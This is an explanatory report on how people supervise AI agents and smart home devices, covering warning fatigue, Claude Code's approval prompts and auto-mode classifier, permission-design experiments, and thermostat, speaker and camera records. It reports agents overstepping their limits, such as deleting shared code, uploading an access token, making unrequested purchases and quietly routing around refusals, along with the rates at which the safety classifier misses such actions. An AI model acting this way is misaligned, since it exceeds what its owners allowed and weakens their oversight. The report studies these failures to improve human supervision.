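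This seems to conflict with the 2013 finding that extra clicks in Chrome deterred hardly anyone. One explanation is that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as many times as they need to. An obstacle would then help only if it came before the decision and drew attention to the part of the message that matters. In an older experiment, people ignored risky messages less often when the answer buttons changed places at random, so that a click made out of habit could land on the wrong button.

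All of these measures take time, including on the many occasions when nothing is wrong, and that can annoy users. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) summarizes research on phone security notifications in which people who felt more irritated than afraid tended to reject the advice. Making every prompt harder to dismiss could therefore make inattentive users hostile to the warnings.

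### Is it careless to ignore a warning?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who click through warnings are often behaving sensibly, though security experts had long described them as lazy or ignorant. Following security advice takes time and effort every day, while the harm it prevents is rare, so a person can lose more by following the advice than by ignoring it.

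Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through certificate warnings may be rational. They cite earlier research in which configuration mistakes caused false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month in 2014. Someone who saw one harmless warning a month for ten years and obeyed them all would have abandoned 120 website visits and gained nothing.

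People clicked through the unreliable certificate warnings far more often than the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. This difference also suggests that users paid some attention to what a warning was about.

Herley's argument is less convincing about the moment of decision. A person weighing costs and benefits needs to look at what is at stake, but many people who clicked through did so within a second and a half. A red background also shouldn't matter to someone making that calculation, but it did to the students in the app store. Anderson and colleagues concluded from their 2014 scans that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works rather than laziness or carelessness. Getting used to a warning that is nearly always wrong is probably sensible, but the habit then applies to the rare warning that is right, and the person no longer looks closely enough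 to tell the difference.

Training might help if users were merely careless, but the students had training, a quiz and a penalty. If false alarms cause the problem, as Herley argues, developers have to remove them. Browsers do some of this by deciding without the user. In 2013, Firefox silently blocked harmful material that an otherwise normal page tried to load. Chrome instead showed a full-page warning, which users might not believe because they trusted the site.

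### What carries over to personal agents

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but several of the results concern human attention rather than browsers and should apply to agents too. Students who knew exactly what to look for paid less attention over time with fewer than five requests a day, even though about a third of the requests were risky. An agent that asks about every email and purchase could easily exceed that number, and its owner would have even less reason to keep reading because nearly all of the requests would be for things she wants.

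The appearance of an approval prompt matters for the same reason. If an agent asks permission to share a home address in the same kind of chat bubble it uses for weather reports, the owner may skim past it out of habit. Prompts for rare and irreversible actions should look different and perhaps require a different response, such as typing the amount of a payment or choosing what to share. Constantly changing the design of every prompt is riskier, because an owner who never knows what a genuine prompt looks like might find it harder to recognize a fake one.

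Designers should also put the facts that could change the owner's mind in the prompt itself. Robb's permission covered offers and his address, and he probably wouldn't have read a "Learn more" link explaining this. Firefox's stored exceptions were an early feature similar to "Allow Always", but much narrower, since each covered one certificate on one website. When users opened the dialog, they unticked the box for a permanent exception 21.3% of the time, so a noticeable minority will limit a permission if they are shown the choice.

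The most successful part of Chrome's redesign is harder to copy for agents. Google could highlight the button for leaving because it knew in advance which choice was safer, but an agent's developer often doesn't know. Whether the $154 grocery order should be approved, for example, depends on whether the owner meant her limit to include the delivery fee. Refusing can also do harm, such as leaving a household without food or letting a booking expire. Highlighting either "Approve" or "Refuse" would therefore lead some owners to make the wrong choice. Opinionated design suits the few actions that almost nobody would want, such as sending a password to a stranger, but a developer could block most of those.

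For the rest, the owner has to understand the request, a goal that Felt and colleagues did not reach with browser warnings. It may be easier to reach with a shopping agent, because its prompts concern prices, dates and addresses, which people deal with every day, while Felt and colleagues had to explain an encrypted connection in a sentence or two. But a certificate warning always describes the same danger, and an agent's owner has to work out what could go wrong with each new request. Robb knew what an address and an offer were, but he misjudged how much the agent would do with his permission, and plain vocabulary alone would not have corrected that.

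The click-through rate is also a poor measure of whether owners read an agent's prompts. Akhawe and Felt could treat 0% as the ideal for every browser warning, because users should heed the valid ones and browsers should remove the others. An owner who approves nearly everything an agent proposes may have stopped reading, or her agent may nearly always propose what she wants. To find out which, a developer could adapt Bravo-Lillo's method by occasionally changing an important detail in a harmless test prompt and checking whether the owner notices.

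Agent requests also differ from browser warnings in their timing. A browser warning interrupts someone who is at the screen and knows which site she was trying to open. An agent may interrupt its owner at work or while she is making dinner to ask about a task she set up days ago. She then has to remember what she asked for before she can judge the request. The browser studies did not test how well people do this, since their participants had started the task moments earlier.

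## Approval prompts, automatic review and rules set in advance

A developer can limit an agent by having it ask the owner to approve each action, having a second AI model check its actions, or letting the owner set rules in advance. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from programmers, who adopted agents when few other people had, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

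### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. By default, it asks permission before doing either. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. A newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click reflexively.

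Users may well approve prompts without reading them, but an approval rate can't show whether they do. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Suppose that 3 in every 100 requests are for actions the user would not want. A user who reads every prompt and refuses all three approves 97% of requests, one who catches only one of the three approves 99%, and one who never reads the prompts approves 100%.

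The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Some have presumably learned that the agent is reliable and that they can read its requests less closely. Habituation would look the same in an overall approval rate, because the rate doesn't show how often people approve requests they should refuse.

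### How auto mode sorts actions

Programmers tired of approval prompts used to have two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, but they had to reconfigure it for each new thing they wanted the agent to do. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The company keeps a log of cases in which agents used by its own staff went wrong. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of a project's code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user intended.

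Auto mode, which the company built to catch such actions without constant prompts, sorts the agent's proposed actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run immediately. These are actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has given standing permission for. However, turning on auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, because they would let the most damaging commands run without a check.

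The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder. These also go ahead, because programmers can review and reverse them using version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to let the action through. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning at length. The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Other software first removes the agent's own comments so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the decision. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

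When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 total in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the whole process.

| Test material | Error | Quick check alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked (false alarm) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
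| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed (miss) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Dangerous action allowed (miss) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. With only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

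In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission, without checking whether it covered an action with such large consequences. People also disagree about what a permission covers, as Robb and Meta did over "Allow Always."

For the hypothetical owner whose agent takes 1,000 actions a month, two of them unwanted, these rates would mean about four wrongly blocked actions a month and one missed unwanted action every three months. Most of the wrongly blocked actions would not inconvenience her, because the agent would find another way without telling her. But Anthropic measured the rates on programming work, and two of the three tiers suit a household badly. There is no version control for a message to a landlord, and reading is not always harmless at home, where an owner may object to the agent opening private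 messages at all. A household version would therefore have to send many more actions to the classifier.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company has nevertheless made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that in the newer safety data auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, and worries more about prompt injection.

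### An experiment with three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared prompts, automatic review and rules among people who resemble the owners of personal agents more closely than programmers do. Yan recruited adults in the United States through the research platform UserTesting on August 4 and 5, 2026, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after exclusions Yan had specified in advance.

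They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. It handled their inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was going traveling, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

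Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The 34 people in this group had to allow or deny all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** An AI model had assessed the actions before the study. It let 8 go ahead and referred 10 to the 44 participants in this group. It never blocked anything itself, unlike auto mode.
- **Rules set in advance.** Before the day began, 35 people wrote one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could tell the assistant to do such things automatically, to ask first or never to do them. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

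All groups saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient. The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but only three of the 11 actions that the task required. Any overreach in that group therefore went ahead because a participant approved it.

Yan measured the share of overreach each group blocked and the share of required actions that went through, since a person could block all overreach by refusing everything. The study also counted the prompts and measured how long people spent on decisions, including writing rules.

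| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences among the actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design.

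The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%. But writing the rules took time, so people saved only about 13 seconds overall, a difference that could be due to chance. An owner who used the same rules for months would save more time, since she would write them only once.

These results also help interpret the 93% approval rate in Claude Code. The people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the required ones and 40% of the overreach, so they were clearly paying some attention. If they behaved the same way with an agent that overreached once in 100 requests, their overall approval rate would be 93.6%. If they caught every instance of overreach, it would be 93.2%. A company looking at its usage statistics could hardly tell these two groups apart.

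### One purchase under each design

In the evening, the assistant tried to buy the $25 lounge pass. Nobody had asked for one, though some travelers might have appreciated it.

Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 11 allowed the purchase, which was one of 18 prompts. Under automatic review, the model compared the purchase with the task and referred it to the participant, and a similar share, 17 of 44, allowed it. These participants saw fewer prompts, most of them about things they had not requested, but they were not noticeably stricter.

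In the third group, the outcome depended on a spending rule that people set before they knew what the assistant would try to buy. Participants who chose "never" avoided the lounge pass but also lost the $35 ride to the airport, which the task required. Those who let the assistant spend money automatically got both without being asked. Most people, 31 of the 35, avoided this trade-off by telling the assistant to ask first, and 19 of them approved the lounge pass when it asked.

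A spending limit would not have solved the problem, because the unwanted purchase was cheaper than the wanted one. The rule would have had to be something like "buy only what I asked for". Software can't apply such a rule by checking an amount or a category. A model has to judge what the person asked for, which brings back automatic review and its mistakes.

### Why the rules protected people less

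Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic approval for 10. For most rules, they would therefore still have to decide later, through an ordinary prompt.

Across the 35 people, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, and 15 ran automatically. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved almost 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead, and all but two people approved at least one.

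Broad categories explain part of the reluctance to write firm rules, as the lounge pass shows, but they don't explain the choices about private information. The task did not require the assistant to read any, so "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with the task. Only 10 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask first". They could not have known in advance that the assistant wouldn't need private information, and may have wanted to be able to allow access.

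This group's much higher approval rate when prompted is harder to explain. They saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask first", so the strictest people may have dropped out of the comparison by choosing "never". But this cannot account for the whole gap. Even if everyone who did not see a given prompt would have refused it, the group would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action.

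Haste is not an obvious explanation either, because people with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, slightly longer than the eight seconds of those who had to decide on everything. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, or perhaps they trusted a prompt more when they had requested it themselves. The experiment can't settle this, because Yan did not ask people for their reasons.

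Some participants also went against their earlier views. Before the task, everyone had answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should look through their bank accounts without being asked. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask first" rule was prompted to approve a kind of action for which they had answered "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. At the end, participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would not have discovered the difference.

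Approving overreach is not necessarily a mistake, because Yan defined it as going beyond the assigned task, and people may welcome help they did not request. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, which is hard to see as a failure of protection. Excluding that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreach prompts they saw, while people who decided on every action approved 32%.

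The experiment has other weaknesses. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and people might guard their real bank account more closely. An 11-minute session is also weak evidence of how they would behave after months of prompts. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later added participants only to the group with rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. The gap was somewhat larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample, although that sample included only 16 people with rules. The designs also differed in several ways, so the results don't show that writing rules is harmful in itself.

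Firm rules would also be harder to apply outside the laboratory, where a system has to work out which category each action belongs to for thousands of tools made by different companies. The study relied on categories that its author had checked by hand. Yan built a classifier to do this automatically and tested it on 120 tools that three people had labeled. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered. An owner who told her agent never to delete anything could still lose files if the classifier put a deletion tool in the wrong category.

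### Predicting the owner's answer

Software could spare owners both the prompts and the rule-writing if it learned to predict their decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about tasks in areas such as health, travel and finance. They decided whether the assistant could share particular information with the tools it was using, and whether it should do the same in future without asking. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested information that the task did not need.

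The researchers' program combines two methods. A language model uses a short profile of the person and any earlier decisions they have made to predict how they would respond to a new request. A recommendation system, like those that suggest films, adds the choices of other people who have decided similarly.

The program predicted people's answers with 66.9% accuracy when it had none of their earlier decisions, 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four earlier tasks, and 85.1% with four to sixteen. People approved 69% of the requests in the test data, so approving every request would have been more accurate than using the program without a history. Of the requests that people refused, the program wrongly granted 30.6% without a history and 15.2% with a full one.

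An owner would probably not accept an assistant that shares about one in seven of the things she wants to keep private. A cautious developer could let the program decide only when it is confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time, but it decided just 26% of requests and left the rest to the person. The program was particularly weak on payment details, where its accuracy was 59.1%. Most of its errors there were refusing requests that people would have granted, which would protect the owner's card but get in the way of shopping, the most common use of Muse.

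The test also left out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues used only the answers in which people had firmly said "always" or "never". As in Yan's experiment, people often did not want to decide in advance. In more than half of the answers, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and the program doesn't predict what they would have said then.

Accuracy here means how often the predictor agrees with the person, who may be wrong. When participants mistakenly believed that a task required some piece of information, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. No participant gave appropriate permissions for every item. A predictor that always matched its owner's decisions would repeat her mistakes without giving her another chance to notice them.

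### When approval is not a preference

Participants in that study chose deliberately, after the researchers had primed them to think about privacy. A commercial product would more likely learn from how people answer prompts during a busy day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to give such answers. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

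Of those respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. One interviewee complained that an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

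Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue or time pressure. This is a serious objection to learned permissions. If an owner approves 30 purchases in a row because she is busy, a program that learns from her clicks will treat her inattention as consent and start making purchases without asking. Yan suggests that if an owner keeps approving messages to one person, the software could instead propose a standing permission for that recipient alone and wait for her to confirm it. She might confirm that out of habit too, but a mistake would affect only one recipient.

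About three quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain greater control of the computer, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more comfortable letting an agent read than letting it make changes. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions. Still, the answers are consistent with people paying more attention to requests that seem riskier.

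Among the survey respondents, 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email and other personal information. A programmer can keep such a rule and still use a coding agent for plenty of work, but someone who wants an agent to answer her email has to give it access to that email. Owners of personal agents therefore routinely grant access that most of these specialists would refuse.

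One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to try another approach, and auto mode depends on it. But refusing a step can mean either that the agent should find another way or that it should give up on the goal, and an ordinary "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between them.

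### Preventing bad actions and catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of supervising an agent that operates a computer on a person's behalf. The study had 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved.

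The choice of strategy affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more reliably than whether they managed to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people using them were not as clearly better at stopping those that still occurred. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' own ratings, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in how much they trusted the agent.

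The participants' comments suggest that correction is difficult because, even with a way to intervene, people have to recognize when their judgment is needed while the agent is working. Yan's results fit this explanation. Every prompt for an overreach action had a "Deny" button, but even the most careful group left it unused 40% of the time.

Developers of personal agents may therefore do better to stop unwanted actions before the owner has to judge them than to add prompts. Automatic review can stop some of these actions, and so can a few firm rules against things an owner never wants, such as public posts in her name. But the classifier in auto mode misses some dangerous actions, and firm rules also block useful ones, so some decisions will still reach the owner.

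The prompts for those decisions could give her more help than the ones in Yan's experiment, which showed participants what each action would do and cost but left them to work out that it lay outside the task. In the group with automatic review, a model had already compared every action with the person's request, so the prompt for the lounge pass could have said "You did not ask for this". That would have told people why the purchase needed their attention. A developer could test the line by repeating the experiment with and without it.

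## Thermostats, voice assistants and cameras in the home

Household devices mostly act without asking and keep a record that residents can check afterwards, because a thermostat that asked permission every time it turned on the heating would be more trouble than one with a dial. Studies and reviews of a thermostat, two brands of speaker and a camera service show how often people open these records and how far they can rely on them.

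### A thermostat that writes its own schedule

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature records how people adjust the temperature, produces a weekly schedule after about a week and keeps revising it. Another feature, Auto-Away, switches to a temperature that uses less energy if a motion sensor detects nobody passing the device for about two hours. An app shows the schedule and an Energy History, which lists when the heating or cooling ran.

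In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 homes with a Nest. One person in each of ten homes also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants liked the device, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. They had much more trouble with the features that were supposed to control it for them.

One man's pregnant daughter disliked the heat when she visited, so the family turned the temperature down. The Nest thermostat added the change to its daily schedule because it could detect the new setting but not the reason for it. The man had been happy with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it and said he felt he had lost control. Another participant called his "arrogant" because it did not keep to the temperature he had chosen for the evening.

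Participants also couldn't tell how the device used their adjustments. They wondered whether frequent changes would confuse it, how it handled people who wanted different temperatures, and whether it had finished learning. One wrote in his diary that the instructions called for trust, "perhaps before trust is earned". Twelve years later, people who tried Operator and Manus in a study by Shome and colleagues had much the same complaint.

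Some people made things worse when they tried to fix a problem, because they had to guess at the rules. One man noticed one afternoon that his home had reached about 80°F. Auto-Away had started while he was working there, so he turned it off. He then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours, in case turning it off hadn't worked. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he still left Auto-Away off because he expected it to fail again. Another man deleted temporary changes that had ended up in his schedule, and the Nest then stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

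Nine of the 19 main users designed or wrote software for a living, and the group was affluent, keen on gadgets and almost entirely male. Most owners of personal agents will have less technical knowledge to help them guess how the software works.

### How owners stopped looking

At first, many participants checked the schedule and the Energy History often, and some benefited. One saw that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. After he raised the temperature setting by one degree, the air conditioner ran six or seven hours a day.

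Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the homes 12 to 21 months after the Nest was installed and interviewed 15 people. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at either page. Only two said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy. One man who hadn't checked it for about a year said he had faith in it because it was "a computerized thing" and lit up when he put his hand near it.

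When the researchers asked everyone to open the two pages for the interview, people in four of the nine homes discovered that the Nest was not doing what they thought. One man's air conditioning had cooled his empty home over a weekend because the setting for absences was 80°F, while his usual daytime setting was 85°F. He had probably never changed the absence setting since installation. A couple had seen on a phone that their Nest was in Away mode when they left on a Friday, but it came back on and cooled the house while they were gone. In another home, a woman said the Nest knew what temperature the family liked at different times of day. Her husband then found that one of their two Nests had no schedule.

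All of them had been satisfied until they looked. The man whose home reached 80°F found out within hours because he was there, while nobody was in the empty house to feel the cold air. People quickly notice an automated mistake that makes them uncomfortable, but many of a personal agent's mistakes, such as spending $4 too much or telling a stranger its owner's address, have no effect that the owner can feel.

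It may be reasonable to ignore a thermostat, since a weekend of unnecessary cooling is a small loss compared with the effort of checking for months. The woman whose Nest had cooled the house over the weekend said she might start checking it before leaving, then quickly admitted that she wouldn't. By then she knew that not checking could lead to unnecessary cooling. Before the interview, she and the others had stopped checking because they believed everything was working, which is a much weaker reason to stop.

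### Why did the heating come on at 3 a.m.?

Suppose the heating comes on at 3 a.m. and wakes a resident. With a thermostat like the Nest, this could have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | An answer that would help | What the resident can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the heating up one cold night and the thermostat made it a habit | "You chose 70°F at 3 a.m. last Tuesday, and it is now in the schedule" | Delete the entry |
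| Someone else in the home has just turned it up | "Set to 70°F from a phone at 2:58 a.m." | Talk to that person |
| The home cooled below the night setting | "It is 61°F inside, and your night setting is 62°F" | Lower the setting or leave it |
| An old entry is still in force | "From the schedule you typed in last November" | Change the entry |

She needs to know what caused this particular event, in terms of something she can change. A general description of how Auto-Schedule works would not help her identify the cause, because it would be true in all four cases.

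The Nest did provide some information of this kind. One participant saw in his schedule that he had set 75°F at the thermostat on a Wednesday at 4:30, and that the learning feature had copied the setting to the other four weekdays. He could then decide whether to keep it. An owner wrote in Scientific American that the Nest labeled a day of heavy cooling as due to the weather, which had reached 102°F, and marked another hot day with an "away" icon because the family had been at the lake. The labels appeared only afterwards, but the writer found them useful for understanding the household's air conditioning use.

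Several Nest owners needed to know why Auto-Away had not started, rather than why the device had done something. One man thought he had caused the problem by telling the device too often that he was at home, but months later he decided that the thermostat was poorly placed to detect people. A message explaining why Auto-Away had not started on a given day could have spared him the guesswork. A 2009 paper by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which Yang and Newman cite, found that "why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility" of systems that respond to their surroundings.

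Yang and Newman doubt that such answers are enough, because owners have to ask for them. Nest owners wanted to understand the device only when something had gone wrong. This is a particular problem for "why not" questions, since a couple who don't know that their house was cooled all weekend won't ask why Auto-Away failed to prevent it.

As an alternative, Yang and Newman propose incidental intelligibility, which means putting small pieces of explanation into things people are already doing. They also suggest exception flagging, which lets people mark an adjustment as a one-off so that the device does not learn from it. The two would work well together. When the family turned the temperature down for their daughter, the display could have shown "Repeat this every day?" That would have prevented the unwanted change and taught them that the Nest learns from each adjustment. Yang and Newman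 admit that people may not know at the time whether an adjustment is an exception. People would also soon start dismissing the question if it appeared after every adjustment.

Personal agents have the same difficulty with memory. An owner who orders a gluten-free cake for a guest may find that her agent buys gluten-free bread the next week. If the agent's software recorded which instruction led to each stored preference, she could trace the bread to the cake order and delete the preference. The explanation for the bread should come from that record rather than from the agent's own account.

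### The speaker history that few people open

Smart speakers keep a much more detailed record than thermostats do. Amazon and Google store what people say to their voice assistants, and the account holder can read, play and delete the entries.

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. Fifteen knew about the speakers' recordings. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 owners and found far less awareness. Only 44% knew they could see their past interactions on the company's website, and 48.3% knew the company kept the recordings indefinitely.

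The larger survey gives the better estimate of how many people know, although its participants came from an online work platform and were probably more comfortable with technology than average. Part of the gap may also come from the questions, because Malkin and colleagues asked about a page on a website, and someone who had only seen the recordings in the phone app might have said no.

Few people read the history regularly, even when they knew about it. In the survey, 37 of the 116 owners had looked at it at least once, and three did so regularly. Most looked out of curiosity, and others wanted to find out what the speaker had misheard. Eleven of the 17 users interviewed had looked to see what they had said or whether anything funny had happened, and only one had deleted anything.

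One reason people seldom review their voice assistant histories is that the histories are long and mostly dull. Malkin and colleagues retrieved a median of 1,850 interactions per person, which would take more than two and a half hours to review at five seconds each. Of the recordings played in their survey, 14.9% contained only the word that wakes the speaker, and another 14% were requests for music or other audio. One user told Lau and colleagues that he normally had no reason to go through his history.

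The survey also found that more people wanted to delete recordings than had ever done so. Malkin and colleagues built a browser extension that picked five of each person's recordings at random and played them during the survey. More than 10% of the recordings were accidental, such as background noise or speech not meant for the device. Participants said they would delete about a quarter of the recordings they heard, and 44.8% wanted to delete at least one, but only about 8% had ever deleted any. Some had not known the recordings existed, and one was shocked to hear her son's voice.

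So people who would never read a long record may respond to a few items from it. An agent could do something similar by showing its owner five actions every Sunday, but choosing them at random would usually miss rare mistakes. If the agent took 1,000 actions in a month and the owner would object to two of them, five random actions would include either one only about 1% of the time. The software would have to choose actions that were unusual, expensive or hard to reverse.

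A history also can't show that it is complete. Three of the users in the interviews took the logs as evidence that the speaker recorded only their commands, but one person who had decided against buying a speaker pointed out that it might be recording other conversations too. Some owners also distrusted the mute button. If they really wanted the speaker to stop listening, they would unplug it, which one owner considered safer "because I understand how electricity works".

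### A camera that describes the day

In autumn 2025, Google introduced a feature in which its AI model, Gemini, writes descriptions of what home cameras film. Short versions appear in notifications on the owner's phone, and a daily summary called Home Brief covers the day's events at home. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, customers don't need to open every recorded event to find out what happened. An owner who would never watch hours of footage may well read a summary, but the summary is then all she knows about the day unless she has a reason to check it.

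Early users had mixed results. Android Authority's *Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) reported that some found the summaries accurate, while others read about ghosts in their homes or about the wrong animals and objects. When a 9to5Google reviewer used a leaf blower in the backyard, Gemini switched partway through to describing it as a rake. The same review cites a more serious failure found by The Verge, in which a homeowner carried a shotgun past a camera and Gemini called it a "garden tool". Gemini also left a knife out of its summary. According to 9to5Google, these problems carry over into Home Brief.

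A summary that mentions a ghost will probably make the owner open the video, but she would have no reason to check an entry about someone with a garden tool. The errors that matter most in a written summary are therefore the ones that describe ordinary events. Searching may not help much either. Google lets people search their footage by typing what they are looking for and recommends using keywords from the descriptions, so a search for "gun" could easily miss a clip that the model had described as gardening.

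The 9to5Google reviewer also noticed that Gemini tends to be vague about objects it can't identify. Vague wording is better than a wrong label, but the owner can't tell whether the object was unimportant or the model was uncertain. A description such as "a person carrying a long object that could not be identified" would give her a reason to check the footage.

Google has since added to the feature repeatedly. In a release note dated June 2, Google (2026) announced that people in all supported markets would be able to ask for a Home Brief by voice. That month, it also added a memory for household pets (Diaz, 2026, *Pets are family, too*) and improved the detection of sounds and familiar faces (McNeal, 2026, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*). In November, the cameras began to include sounds such as breaking glass and footsteps in their descriptions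 (Sharma, 2026, *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*). This requires the Advanced subscription. Google also made the newest wired cameras better at ignoring movement outside the areas an owner has selected, which should reduce false alarms.

Sound will help with some events, such as gunshots, which are on the list of sounds the cameras can describe. But a person who walks past with a shotgun makes no such noise. Correcting mistakes about what an object is will require better vision or a person who looks at the picture.

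Many owners check the evidence behind an alert if doing so takes no effort. Camera notifications normally include a small image or short clip, which people use to judge whether the alert matters. *Google Home bug leaves Nest camera notifications without video previews* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that these previews disappeared for some owners with Android phones in early November 2026. The cameras kept recording, but owners had to open the app to see what had set off an alert. Their complaints suggest that they had been checking the previews routinely. A written description is more trustworthy when the evidence appears beside it, so an agent's feed could show the supermarket's receipt next to "Ordered groceries, $154".

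### One resident's record is about the others too

In almost all homes with more than one person, one resident sets up the device and the others live with it. In 15 of the 19 Nest homes, Yang and Newman spoke only to the main user, but learned that other residents often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat. One father set the schedule by hand because he thought his family chose wasteful temperatures and did not want the Nest to learn from them. His family could still turn the heating up, but their preferences no longer affected the schedule.

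The person who sets up a device usually also controls its records. When Malkin and colleagues played smart speaker owners recordings from their own devices, 32.4% of the recordings were mainly of someone else in the household and 4.3% were of a guest. More than half of the owners who had looked through their history had found other people's interactions. Only four had discussed one with the person recorded, and three of those cases involved children.

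Owners can easily use such records to watch other people, even when they mean no harm. One user told Lau and colleagues that checking what house sitters had asked the speaker was "a little voyeuristic" but entertaining. A couple with a Nest thermostat used to phone their housekeeper to ask whether she had adjusted the temperature after cleaning. With the app, they could check without her necessarily knowing. More seriously, Malkin and colleagues cite news reports that abusers increasingly use smart home devices against their partners.

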